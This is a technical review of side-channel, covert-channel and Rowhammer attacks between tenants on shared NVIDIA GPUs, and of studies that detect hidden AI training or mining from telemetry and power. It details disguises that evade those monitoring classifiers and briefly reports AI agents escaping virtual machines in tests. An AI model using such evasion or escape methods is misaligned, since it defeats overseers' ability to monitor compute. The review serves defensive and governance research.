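Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, attacked NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a 72-core Arm processor and a Hopper-generation GPU, like the H100, in one module. The link between them is fast enough for a GPU program to work directly on data in the processor's memory, but the GPU's own memory is faster, so the GH200 is designed to move frequently read data there. Counters in the GPU record how often it reads each region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the GPU interrupts the driver, which copies a 64-kilobyte page from that region into GPU memory. A program can tell that one of its pages has migrated because reading the page becomes faster.

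The GPU has a limited pool of counters. If a program reads a new region when no counter is free, the GPU takes a counter from another region, and that region's count is lost. To measure the pool, the researchers read a target page 254 times, two short of the migration threshold. They then read other pages before reading the target twice more. The target migrated if it had kept its counter, but stayed put if the GPU had reassigned the counter, because its count had restarted. When the researchers read about 360 to 380 other pages, the pool ran out and the target usually stayed put.

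The experiment gave the same result when repeated with two processes, one reading the target and the other reading the other pages. It gave the same result again when the processes ran in separate MIG instances, which still shared one pool of counters.

Working out the pool's exact structure required a modified driver. The pool holds 256 counters in eight sets of 32, and each counter covers two megabytes of physical memory. The first estimate was too high because some pages lay in the same two megabytes and so shared a counter. The attack itself doesn't need the modified driver, which a real attacker could not install on a provider's host. An ordinary user can request memory in blocks of 512 megabytes, and each block contains regions from all eight sets.

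In each short round of the covert channel, the receiver reads one of its own pages almost to the threshold, pauses, and then reads it until it reaches the threshold. To send a 1, the sender reads enough pages during the pause to push out the receiver's counter, so the receiver's page does not migrate. To send a 0, the sender does nothing and the page migrates. In a test with 10,000 random bits, the channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

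A second leak comes from the host's driver software. NVIDIA does not offer vGPU on Arm machines, so MIG tenants on a GH200 run in containers and share this driver. The driver handles migration requests through the same queue as page faults, and it needs locks that other memory operations may be holding. On an idle machine, a page usually migrates within the time of 20 to 30 further reads, so a longer wait means that something else is keeping the driver busy. A sender that deliberately kept the driver busy reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but the channel worked in only about half of the runs because the researchers could not control how much the driver had to do.

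### Recognising a neighbour's work

A spy with no accomplice can also measure these delays. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded them while a victim in another MIG instance ran one of 25 NVIDIA sample programs, and trained a classifier on 100 recordings of each program. The classifier identified the program correctly about 94% of the time. When the victim ran one of 20 language models instead, the best classifier was also correct about 94% of the time.

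They report 89% for 25 benchmarks that run only on the CPU, which would mean that a spy on the GPU can learn about a tenant who never uses the GPU. The measurement may well be right, but their explanation seems incomplete. They attribute the delays to a lock on a process's memory map, but Linux keeps a separate lock for each process. The victim's lock should therefore not delay the spy's pages, so some other shared part of the system must be carrying at least some of the signal.

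All these classifiers choose from a fixed list. With 20 models on the list, guessing would be right 5% of the time, so 94% accuracy is a real leak. But a real tenant might run a model that isn't on the list, or one that its owner has modified. The 20 models were also small, with at most about three billion parameters, while the largest models occupy many whole GPUs and so don't run in a MIG instance.

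Accuracy was lower when the researchers trained a classifier on one machine and tested it on another. They trained it on recordings from CloudLab, a research testbed, and tested it on recordings from a GH200 at Lambda, a commercial cloud with different driver and software versions. It identified 72% of the models correctly. This classifier also used different features from the earlier ones, so the change of machine may not account for the whole drop. The 72% figure is probably the better guide to a real attack, since an attacker would usually have to prepare on one machine and spy on another.

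The same delays gave a rough estimate of how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model was processing. A model takes longer to produce more tokens, so the spy looked for the pattern that the victim's program left when it shut down and estimated the number of tokens from the elapsed time. The average error was 4.6 tokens. The test used 20 prompts and one model, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, which handled one prompt at a time. The test recordings also appear to come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings. A busy commercial service would process many prompts together, which would make the end of one answer hard to detect.

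Attackers can also use the shared counters for spying. A classifier picked the right program from a list of ten about 95% of the time, but only after the researchers had rewritten the victim programs to keep their data in CPU memory. A program that keeps all its data in GPU memory does not affect these counters.

### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attacker and victim do not need to share a physical NVLink connection, because contention in the driver is enough to cause the delays.

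On NVLink the researchers have the better argument, since both leaks arise in the counters and the driver. "Coarse-grained" is a fair description of the spying results, though, because the spy learned which model was running and roughly how much text it handled, but recovered no prompts or model weights. The real disagreement seems to be about who should share a GH200. NVIDIA advertises MIG as hardware-enforced isolation but advises clouds to give each tenant a whole server where they can. A provider that puts unrelated tenants in neighbouring MIG instances is relying more on the advertised isolation than on that advice.

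Like other side-channel attacks, this one causes no refused access for a monitor to log. But the provider controls the driver on a container host and could count page migrations. In one experiment, the spy took about 16,000 samples a second, moving to a new page after each migration. That rate might stand out, although a legitimate job whose data exceeds the GPU's memory also migrates many pages.

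### Other leaks between MIG instances

MIG was already known to leave some hardware shared between instances on GPUs older than the GH200. A GPU keeps recent address translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) so that it doesn't have to look them up again. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that all MIG instances on A100-generation GPUs used the same last-level TLB. Ordinary programs rarely need this buffer, because the buffers closer to the compute units already hold most of their translations. But an attacker can deliberately fill it to slow down a program in another instance.

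The researchers tested their covert channel on Puzl, a commercial cloud that rented out MIG instances. The channel carried 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy, and still carried more than 25,000 while the victim was training a neural network. The researchers could also tell which of six machine learning frameworks a neighbour was using.

*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reports that NVIDIA has since mitigated the TLB leak on Hopper GPUs, but it describes a different leak on the H100. This one involves memory barriers, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. A barrier in one MIG instance slightly delays certain reads in the others, even though each instance has its own part of the cache. The delay averages less than 1%, but the timing of one type of read instruction is steady enough for a spy to notice it.

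Launching a program on an H100 triggers barriers automatically, and language models launch small GPU programs constantly. GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, makes about 19,000 launches while answering one prompt. Gu and colleagues used three-second recordings to identify which of 20 models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 94% (F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right). For GPT-Neo, they could also tell the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens 97% of the time, again with one prompt at a time.

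The spying did not work on the older A100 and A30, where launching a program doesn't trigger barriers, but a covert channel still works there because a sender can issue barriers itself. NVIDIA therefore closed one leak and opened another in moving from the A100 to the H100, so a provider can't assume that a newer chip isolates its tenants better in every respect. Updating the driver didn't help either, as the results were the same with drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025.

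Even if every cache and buffer were divided, all instances would still share other parts of the chip. *Veiled Pathways*, a 2024 paper by Miao and colleagues, describes leaks between MIG instances through the links to the host and to other GPUs, and through changes in the GPU's memory frequency, which remain visible even when each tenant has separate memory.

One possible remedy for the driver leak on the GH200 is to give each tenant a separate driver, as vGPU does on other machines, but this may not be enough. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a newer attack, *MIGraine* by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida (2026), which uses page faults to spy across MIG instances even when each instance belongs to a separate vGPU.

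### Leaks through vGPU and NVLink

With time-sliced vGPU, programs from different VMs never run on the compute units at the same moment. This rules out attacks that depend on two programs competing for the same part of the chip, but a program can still leave traces that the next one can detect. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) demonstrates such an attack. A spy program filled the last-level TLB during its turn, then checked after the victim's turn which of its entries were gone. The pattern of missing entries showed how the victim had used its memory.

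Jin and colleagues set this up on their own server with an NVIDIA A10, a card that several clouds rent out through vGPU. When the victim opened web pages on a virtual desktop, a classifier identified the right site out of 100 with 91% accuracy. The classifier was trained on recordings from a different VM, which is more realistic than training and testing on the same one. In another experiment, the spy worked out where an opponent was hiding in the video game Counter-Strike 2. NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug, but told them that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

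Passthrough gives each tenant whole GPUs, so none of these leaks inside a chip applies, but NVLink may still connect one tenant's GPU to another's. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found two leaks in NVLink. A transfer takes longer when someone else is using the same link, and some GPU performance counters add up all the traffic on a link, including other users'. Within one VM, a spy could tell which of 18 applications was running on other GPUs, with an F1 score of up to 98%.

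In the test across VMs, the researchers created both VMs themselves, inside one machine with four V100 GPUs that they rented from Google Cloud. Each VM had two of the GPUs. The victim's VM rendered 3D characters in the graphics program Blender. A counter on one of the spy's GPUs showed a faint pattern that followed the victim's traffic, even though that traffic did not cross the link between the two VMs. A classifier used this pattern to identify which of 50 characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of about 89%.

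This demonstrates a leak between two VMs on that hardware, but not between two Google customers, because Google had rented the whole machine to one customer and the researchers divided it themselves. The GPUs were also old, and the study left NVSwitch and third-generation NVLink for later work. A provider that disables links between different tenants' GPUs, as NVIDIA instructs for some servers, would presumably avoid the problem. Restricting how often the counters can be read would help less. When Zhang and colleagues limited the spy to one reading a second, its score in a similar test inside one VM was still above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing.

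### Speed, placement and noise

The speeds of the covert channels give some idea of how much data an attacker could steal. For comparison, *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) measured a channel between two processes that share the same compute units. MIG does not allow this sharing between instances.

| What the two programs share | Hardware | Bits per second | Errors | Source |
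|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuits that load data in each compute unit | H100 without MIG separation | 44,000,000 | Below 1% | *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* |
| An NVLink connection | Two older GPUs (P100 or V100) | 70,590 | 4.8% | *NVBleed* |
| The last-level TLB | A100-generation GPU with MIG | 31,000 | About 0.2% | *TunneLs for Bootlegging* |
| Page counters | GH200 with MIG | 8,500 | 1.5% | *PAGE404* |
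| The driver's queue and locks | GH200 with MIG | 8,100 | 4% | *PAGE404* |
| Side effects of memory barriers | H100 with MIG | 1,570 | Already deducted from the speed | *Behind Bars* |

A 256-bit encryption key would cross the page-counter channel in about 0.03 seconds. The weights of a model with one billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about three weeks. At 44 million bits per second, the same model would take six minutes. So MIG seems to do a lot to protect large files, though it does very little to protect a short secret once an accomplice has it.

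To use any of these channels, the attacker must be on the same hardware as the victim. The experiments on MIG and vGPU mostly assume or arrange this. If a provider places customers at random on 1,000 GPUs with seven MIG instances each, an attacker who rents one instance has less than a 0.1% chance of sharing a GPU with a particular victim. Renting 100 instances raises the chance to about 8%. Real placement is not random, which could help either the attacker or the defender. The NVLink study by Zhang and colleagues cites work in which attackers found ways to share hardware with chosen victims on Google Cloud Run, a container service. Spying on whichever customer happens to share the hardware is much easier, and may be all that some attackers want.

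Noise is another difficulty, because most of the experiments had only a spy and a victim on the GPU. When Gu and colleagues tested their covert channel alongside two extra programs that each launched work 3,000 times a second, its speed fell by about half, to 770 bits per second. The spy also can't tell whose launches it is detecting, so recognising a particular neighbour's model on a GPU with several busy tenants should be a good deal harder than the 94% suggests.

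These experiments don't show how often such attacks happen in real clouds. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that they don't happen, because a tenant who measures delays in its own memory leaves little for anyone to report.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks change data instead of observing it, and they leave traces. DRAM, the memory used in GPUs and ordinary computers, stores bits as small electrical charges. If a program opens the same rows often enough, a bit in a neighboring row can lose its charge and flip before the memory refreshes it. The GDDR6 memory in many workstation GPUs refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds, so the attacker has to cause the flip within that time. The attacker reads only its own rows, so checking addresses doesn't reveal the attack.

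GPUs were hard to attack in this way because NVIDIA does not publish how addresses map to rows, and the caches serve most repeated reads. In *GPUHammer* (2025), University of Toronto researchers overcame both problems on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 that clouds also rent out. They used an instruction that removes data from the GPU's caches and spread the reads over many threads. The attack produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, but a well-placed flip can reduce a neural network's accuracy by up to 80%, according to The Hacker News (2026). Turning on ECC stopped the attack, and NVIDIA recommended it to customers in July 2025.

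In 2026 three groups used bit flips to take control of more than a model. A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, and an attacker who flips the right bit in one can redirect an address to someone else's memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how this lets an ordinary GPU program read and write all of the GPU's memory, which on a shared card would include other tenants' data. GeForge also corrupts GPU page tables. The third attack, GDDRHammer, can reach all of the host processor's memory, according to its co-author Andrew Kwong in *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

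GeForge and GDDRHammer can reach the host only if the IOMMU is off, but GPUBreach works even when it is on. GPUBreach uses its control of the GPU to exploit bugs in NVIDIA's driver and gain root access to the machine. The IOMMU presumably can't prevent this because the GPU has to be able to write to some of the driver's buffers.

The damage from GPUBreach should depend on who owns the driver. Containers use the host's driver, so an attacker who takes it over controls the machine. With passthrough, the tenant has its own driver, and the attacker would still have to escape from the VM. That is a real barrier, but InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents have escaped from ordinary virtual machines in tests.

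*GPUThor* (2026) then weakened the case for relying on ECC. GDDR6 has a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Earlier attacks tried to overwhelm it by opening decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage. The GPUThor team, also in Toronto, instead opened the row next to the victim far more often than the decoys and timed the pattern to suit the defence. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives results for four cards. With ECC off, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for GDDRHammer.

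With so many flips, some land in the same ECC-protected chunk of memory. When three do, the ECC on these cards can mistake them for a single error and "repair" the wrong bit. In a day of hammering one part of an A6000's memory with ECC on, the researchers caused one silent corruption of this kind and 11 errors that ECC detected but could not repair. Each of these 11 errors stopped every program on the card until someone reset it.

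So ECC no longer makes the attack impossible, but it does make the attack very noticeable. At that rate, an attacker would crash the card about 11 times before making one silent change. A provider that investigated why one tenant's card kept failing would have a good chance of catching this. For an attacker who only wanted to disrupt neighbouring tenants, the crashes would be enough.

Corrected errors should give an even earlier warning. In the tests without ECC, single flips were far more common than double ones. With ECC on, each single flip that the card repairs adds to its count of corrected errors, so the count should climb steeply well before the first crash. The researchers advise operators to monitor ECC counters, but the published figures cover uncorrectable and silent errors, not corrected ones, so they don't show how much warning a provider would get.

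These results apply to GDDR6. The A100, H100 and GH200, which run much of the workload in AI clouds, use high-bandwidth memory instead, and a successful attack on GDDR6 doesn't establish that high-bandwidth memory is vulnerable. The A10 uses GDDR6, and clouds divide it between tenants, but it was not one of GPUThor's four cards. A provider that rents out GDDR6 cards would be wise to keep ECC on and avoid putting unrelated tenants on the same card.

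### Leftover data

A simpler attack is to read the data that a neighbour's program leaves in memory when it finishes. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast working area inside each compute unit, before another program used it. On an AMD card, a spy program could collect enough leftover data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

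LeftoverLocals did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs, so it did not expose most AI clouds. Apple fixed the flaw in its newer chips, while Qualcomm and Imagination released patches for their products. AMD announced a mode that clears local memory between programs, but administrators have to turn it on. The flaw now matters mainly because it shows that wiping a GPU has to include local memory as well as main memory.

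The GH200's page counters are a smaller case of the same problem. Nazaraliyev and colleagues had one program read a page 128 times and exit. A second run read the same physical page another 128 times, and the page migrated because the count had carried over. The driver clears the counters only when a program starts on an idle GPU, so as long as one tenant keeps the GPU busy, the others' counts remain. They suggest a spy could use these counts to estimate how often a victim reads a region of memory.

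The attacks described here all ran on GPUs, nearly all of them NVIDIA's, so they give no direct evidence about TPUs. The leaks between MIG instances probably have no close equivalent on TPUs, since Google rents out whole chips. A test of TPU isolation would do better to start with parts that two customers might still share, such as a host's network card or the cabling inside a rack.

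## Laboratory tests of recognising a workload from accelerator usage

Mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account and training a forbidden model break no technical boundary, so a provider has to recognise them from how the tenant uses the accelerator. Several studies in 2026 tested how well workloads can be identified from this usage. Most come from AI governance research, which aims to let inspectors check that a company is not secretly training a large model, but a cloud provider could apply the same methods to its tenants.

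### From readings to a verdict

Most of these studies use classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. Researchers record many jobs of known type, and an algorithm finds the rules that best separate the types.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the broadest test on GPUs, which uses a typical method. Once a second, a monitor collects nine readings through NVML: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. The researchers divide this record into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds. The 30 power readings in a window show whether power is steady, rising or cycling, which a single reading cannot show. From each window, the researchers compute 166 features for the classifier. These are summary numbers such as the average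 power, how much utilization varies, and whether power repeats at a regular interval.

The features go into a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests ending in a category. A tree might first test whether average power exceeds 300 watts, then whether memory use rose during the window. A single tree tends to learn accidental patterns in its examples, so a random forest builds hundreds from different random samples and combines their votes into a rough probability that the window shows training. The operator decides how high the probability must be to raise a flag.

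For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose two forests in sequence. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference (running a finished model). The second forest uses patterns over time instead of absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which differ between GPU models.

A fair test uses recordings that the classifier has not learned from. Neighbouring windows from one job are nearly identical, and here they share half their readings, so splitting them between the training and test sets would make the test far too easy. Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from one run in the same set. But they made 1,404 runs of only 162 workloads, so the training set may still contain runs very similar to those in the test set. In a stricter test on undisguised work, they left every run of a workload out of training and then tested on those runs,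 with an average accuracy of 97.6%.

### Why training, inference and mining look different

Training repeats a three-step cycle. The GPU runs a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then changes the weights (the optimizer update). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The update mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so power draw dips briefly. GPUs that train a model together also exchange results in every cycle, and their arithmetic units do little while they wait. In a large job, the cycle takes about a second, so the pattern in power draw repeats about once a second.

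Inference has only forward passes. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once in the prefill stage, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In the decode stage, it then generates its answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read the model's weights from memory. Users send requests at irregular times, so the load on a busy service doesn't follow a regular cycle. In mining, the GPU repeats one kind of calculation, so its load barely changes.

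Average activity is not enough to distinguish training from other AI work. Rahman and Tajdari compared how much arithmetic 286 configurations of non-training AI work did per byte of memory traffic on an H100. About 35% fell within the range for training, and prefill for language models was particularly close to training. A classifier therefore needs to use changes over time.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that energy use reveals training. Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and a disguise can't remove the difference without removing the weight updates. This is true, but a power reading measures energy per second, not per token. A GPU that serves three times as many tokens as another GPU trains on in the same time would use roughly the same energy. The argument would help a provider much more if the provider also knew how much text the customer had processed.

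Power is also a weak guide to the amount of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much hidden work an A100 could do without using more energy than its declared work might plausibly need. The operator controls the number format, the data and the clock speed, which all affect the energy used per operation. One schedule could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. The worst-case estimate was 116%, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The figure fell to about 6% only under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

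### The NVML results

Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 117 GPU-hours on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200 used in data centers. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, and almost half of those were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and mining.

With all the GPU models pooled, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training (its false positive rate). Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference, so a provider could get an initial classification quickly.

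A classifier trained on eight of the GPU models was at least 99% accurate on the ninth, whichever model was left out. When a classifier was trained on only one model, accuracy stayed above 90% if it was trained on one data-center GPU and tested on another, but often fell below 50% if it was trained on a consumer card and tested on a data-center GPU. A provider would want recordings from several kinds of data-center hardware before relying on these results.

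A cloud provider would also want recordings from its own customers, because the false positive rate depends on which harmless jobs are in the sample. This sample had no inference service with many simultaneous users, which is one of the most common uses of an AI cloud. The largest jobs ran on one server with eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters.

The study assumes that a tenant controls only its own programs and cannot alter the readings. This assumption holds for containers on a provider-run host, but not for passthrough, where the tenant controls the driver.

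### Five rounds of disguise

The researchers created the disguised runs by playing both attacker and defender over repeated rounds. In each round, they designed new ways to make training look like something else, then retrained the classifier on examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise.

The table gives two detection rates for each round. The first is for the classifier as it stood before the round, and the second is for a classifier retrained on disguises other than the one being tested.

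| Round | Type of disguise | Before retraining | Retrained, disguise still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining disguises or regrouping weight updates | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguising training shared between GPUs | 71–100% | At least 99.6% |
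| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier's inner workings | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. On unseen disguises, detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families that did not use inside knowledge of the classifier. The hardest to detect was a fifth-round disguise on a single GPU, which the classifier caught about 43% of the time. This disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that leaves a fainter trace because it changes only a small set of added weights.

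The 95.2% average is probably too optimistic for a provider facing a determined tenant, because the tenant can choose how to disguise its workload. The fifth round assumes that the attacker has obtained the classifier, which a provider could try to prevent. But one first-round family did little more than keep utilization low, and the classifier caught it only 59% of the time when it had not been trained on that family.

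The test for unseen disguises is also fairly easy, since the classifier may have seen several similar ones. The detection rates before retraining are closer to what a provider would face when somebody invents a new type of disguise. In the third round, the classifier caught only about half of the disguised training before it was retrained.

The results for jobs that use several GPUs are more encouraging, and these jobs matter most to a provider worried about large models. GPUs that train together must exchange data in every cycle, so the tenant has more to disguise. But the evidence covers only four families on single servers, and a large training run may use thousands of GPUs across many servers.

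Some disguises also left traces outside the GPU. The researchers connected one desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its total power draw with the power the GPU reported. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during disguises that kept the main processor busy. A provider that measured power for the whole server could look for this difference.

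### A probe on the power cable

A provider can also measure a GPU from outside, without relying on the tenant's driver. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million samples a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

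The classifier, again a pair of random forests, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models absent from its training data. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because its brief dip in power has a different frequency pattern from the computation around it. Most of the useful signal was at fairly low frequencies. Accuracy was still about 95% at a reduced rate of 38,000 samples a second, so a practical probe could sample much more slowly than the one tested.

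They made another 680 recordings of disguised training. The table shows how well the classifier detected each disguise after learning only from the other three, and how much the disguise reduced throughput. Throughput is measured in training tokens per second, compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

| Type of disguise | Throughput lost | Detection when unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 28–56% | 100% |
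| Slowing the job down | 39–42% | 100% |
| Mixing ordinary training with inference | 48–56% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 34–69% | 48–88% |

LoRA mixed with inference was again the hardest disguise to catch. The weight update filled only about 1% of the recording, so it barely changed features calculated over the full five seconds. The researchers then added a rule that searched for a single dip with the right frequency pattern, which raised detection to at least 98%. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure does not measure how well the probe would catch a new disguise.

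The probe study's inference recordings contained only prefill. A real service also spends much of its time on decode, which loads the GPU differently, so the 97% may not hold for ordinary customer traffic. Rahman and Tajdari's readings were far coarser, but they covered more varied hardware and workloads. The two studies therefore don't show which method would work better in a cloud.

Because of the throughput losses, a disguised job would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long to process the same amount of training data. A customer who pays by the hour would have good reason to avoid disguising a job. Someone using a stolen account would not pay the bill, but would have to keep the account open for longer.

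### Results on a different workload or chip

A later experiment suggests that high accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used new recordings from the same type of GPU to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The GPU was running a much smaller language model, with 168 million parameters. One classifier labelled every prefill window as training. The other did so for only 2.4% of prefill windows, but completely missed one run in which training shared the GPU with inference.

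Kimpson also sampled and filtered the current differently, so the change in workload may not be the only cause. Either way, a provider could not have predicted these failures from the published accuracy. It would have to test a classifier on its own equipment, using the kinds of jobs its customers run.

None of these studies tested a TPU. They all used NVIDIA GPUs, and Rahman and Tajdari leave TPUs and other companies' chips to future work. TPU training has the same basic cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, so it probably leaves a recognisable pattern too. But a classifier would need new recordings from TPUs, and nobody has shown that the readings Google publishes are detailed enough. For example, the 10-microsecond samples of TensorCore utilization might miss a short weight update.

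### Finer counters and timed puzzles

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed performance counters to check whether a language model is as large as claimed. A larger model has to load more weights and do more arithmetic, so the counter readings rule out some model sizes. A customer who pays for a large model could use this to check that the provider has not substituted a smaller one. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, covers tests on the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100.

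Collecting such detail can greatly slow a job. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outsider can tell how busy a GPU is without trusting its readings. The outsider sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if another program is using the same circuits. Different puzzles load different parts of the chip, including the tensor cores and the ordinary arithmetic units.

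Their other method fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and occasionally asks for a calculation that needs all of it. On an H100, moving 60 GB of this data to the host's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A language model with 72 billion parameters was large enough to push some of the data out and noticeably slow the answer. The check used little power and barely slowed other work, but few customers would give up 60 GB of GPU memory for it.

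These methods can show that something is using the GPU. The experiments used language-model inference as the competing workload and did not test whether the methods could distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues gave no false positive or false negative rates. A provider already knows that its tenants are using their GPUs, so it would gain little from these methods unless it expected a GPU to be idle.

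### Detecting cryptocurrency mining

Research on mining detection is older. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) reported nearly perfect results for 11 currencies, but they used CPU counters on two laptops and left GPUs to later work. A mining program's profile from one processor model could not be used to recognise it on another. They also pointed out that a miner can disguise its activity by doing extra work or slowing down, but then earns less.

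*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) describes two GPU studies from 2023. Pott and colleagues combined processor counters with NVIDIA's readings of power, temperature, fan speed and utilization, and detected 99.86% of GPU miners. The second study's system, MagTracer, used a magnetic sensor beside the GPU. On 14 GPU models, it caught more than 98% of mining and raised false alarms in less than 0.7% of harmless cases.

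Tanana's own detector was a single decision tree. In a small set of tests, mining kept the GPU busy about 92% of the time with little variation, and filled nearly all its memory. The detector caught eight of ten further mining configurations and missed two that kept varying their load. It wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a benchmark that loaded the GPU much as mining did.

These signs would probably be less useful in an AI cloud than on the desktop computer where Tanana tested them. Training can also keep a GPU steadily busy, and software that serves language models often reserves most of the memory in advance. Tanana says it is unclear whether the detector would work alongside another demanding GPU program, such as AI training. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 mining runs on newer hardware, but only as examples of non-training work. A provider looking for miners would need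 a classifier built for that purpose, or a search of the host's memory for known mining code.

### False alarms on 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a provider rents out 10,000 GPUs for inference only and wants to catch customers who use them for training. If the classifier checks each GPU's usage in separate thirty-second windows, it checks 2,880 windows per GPU each day, or 28.8 million across the fleet. With a false positive rate of 3.06%, it would raise about 881,000 false flags a day even if every customer obeyed the rules.

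If one window in 1,000 contained training, there would be 28,800 such windows, and at 98.9% recall the classifier would flag about 28,500 of them. It would still flag about 880,000 harmless windows, so only about 3% of the flags would be right.

The same calculation works for other cases. If *p* is the share of windows that contain training, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is:

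*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, the result depends mostly on how *f* compares with *p*. For half the flags to be right in this example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly one-thirtieth of the rate in the study. The operator could lower the rate by requiring a higher probability before the classifier raises a flag, but would then miss more of the training.

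In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, about 97% of the windows that the classifier labelled as training were training. That figure is so much higher because training made up more than 60% of their runs, so it would be a poor guide for a provider whose customers rarely train models.

### Grouping windows by job

A provider can combine all the windows from one job and flag the job only if enough of them look like training. Suppose an honest inference job runs on one GPU for a day. If each of its 2,880 windows had an independent 3.06% chance of a false flag, the job would get about 88 false flags and rarely more than 120. A training job of the same length would get about 2,850 flags. A rule that flagged jobs with more than half their windows marked would then make almost no mistakes.

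In practice, windows from one job are not independent. The job runs the same program on the same GPU, so whatever makes one window look like training is likely to affect the next. In an extreme case from Kimpson's results, one classifier was wrong about every prefill window.

If the classifier got either every window of a job right or every window wrong, and 10,000 one-day jobs ran on the 10,000 GPUs, it would wrongly flag about 306 jobs and correctly flag about ten that were training. Again, only about 3% of the flags would be right, although staff could investigate 316 jobs a day much more easily than 900,000 windows. The real result should lie between this case and the one where errors are independent. A provider could estimate where its own result falls by measuring false positives per job on its customers' work.

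In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that tracks the repeating power cycle of a large training run even when its timing drifts, and tested it on simulated power use for a whole data center. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle widely, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones.

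If each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day had given an independent chance of detection, the detector should have caught practically every run. It missed 13%, which suggests that some runs stayed hard to detect all day. The disguise did not reduce throughput, but in small-scale training tests the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. The power data were simulated, and a harmless job with a similar repeating pattern could also set off the detector.

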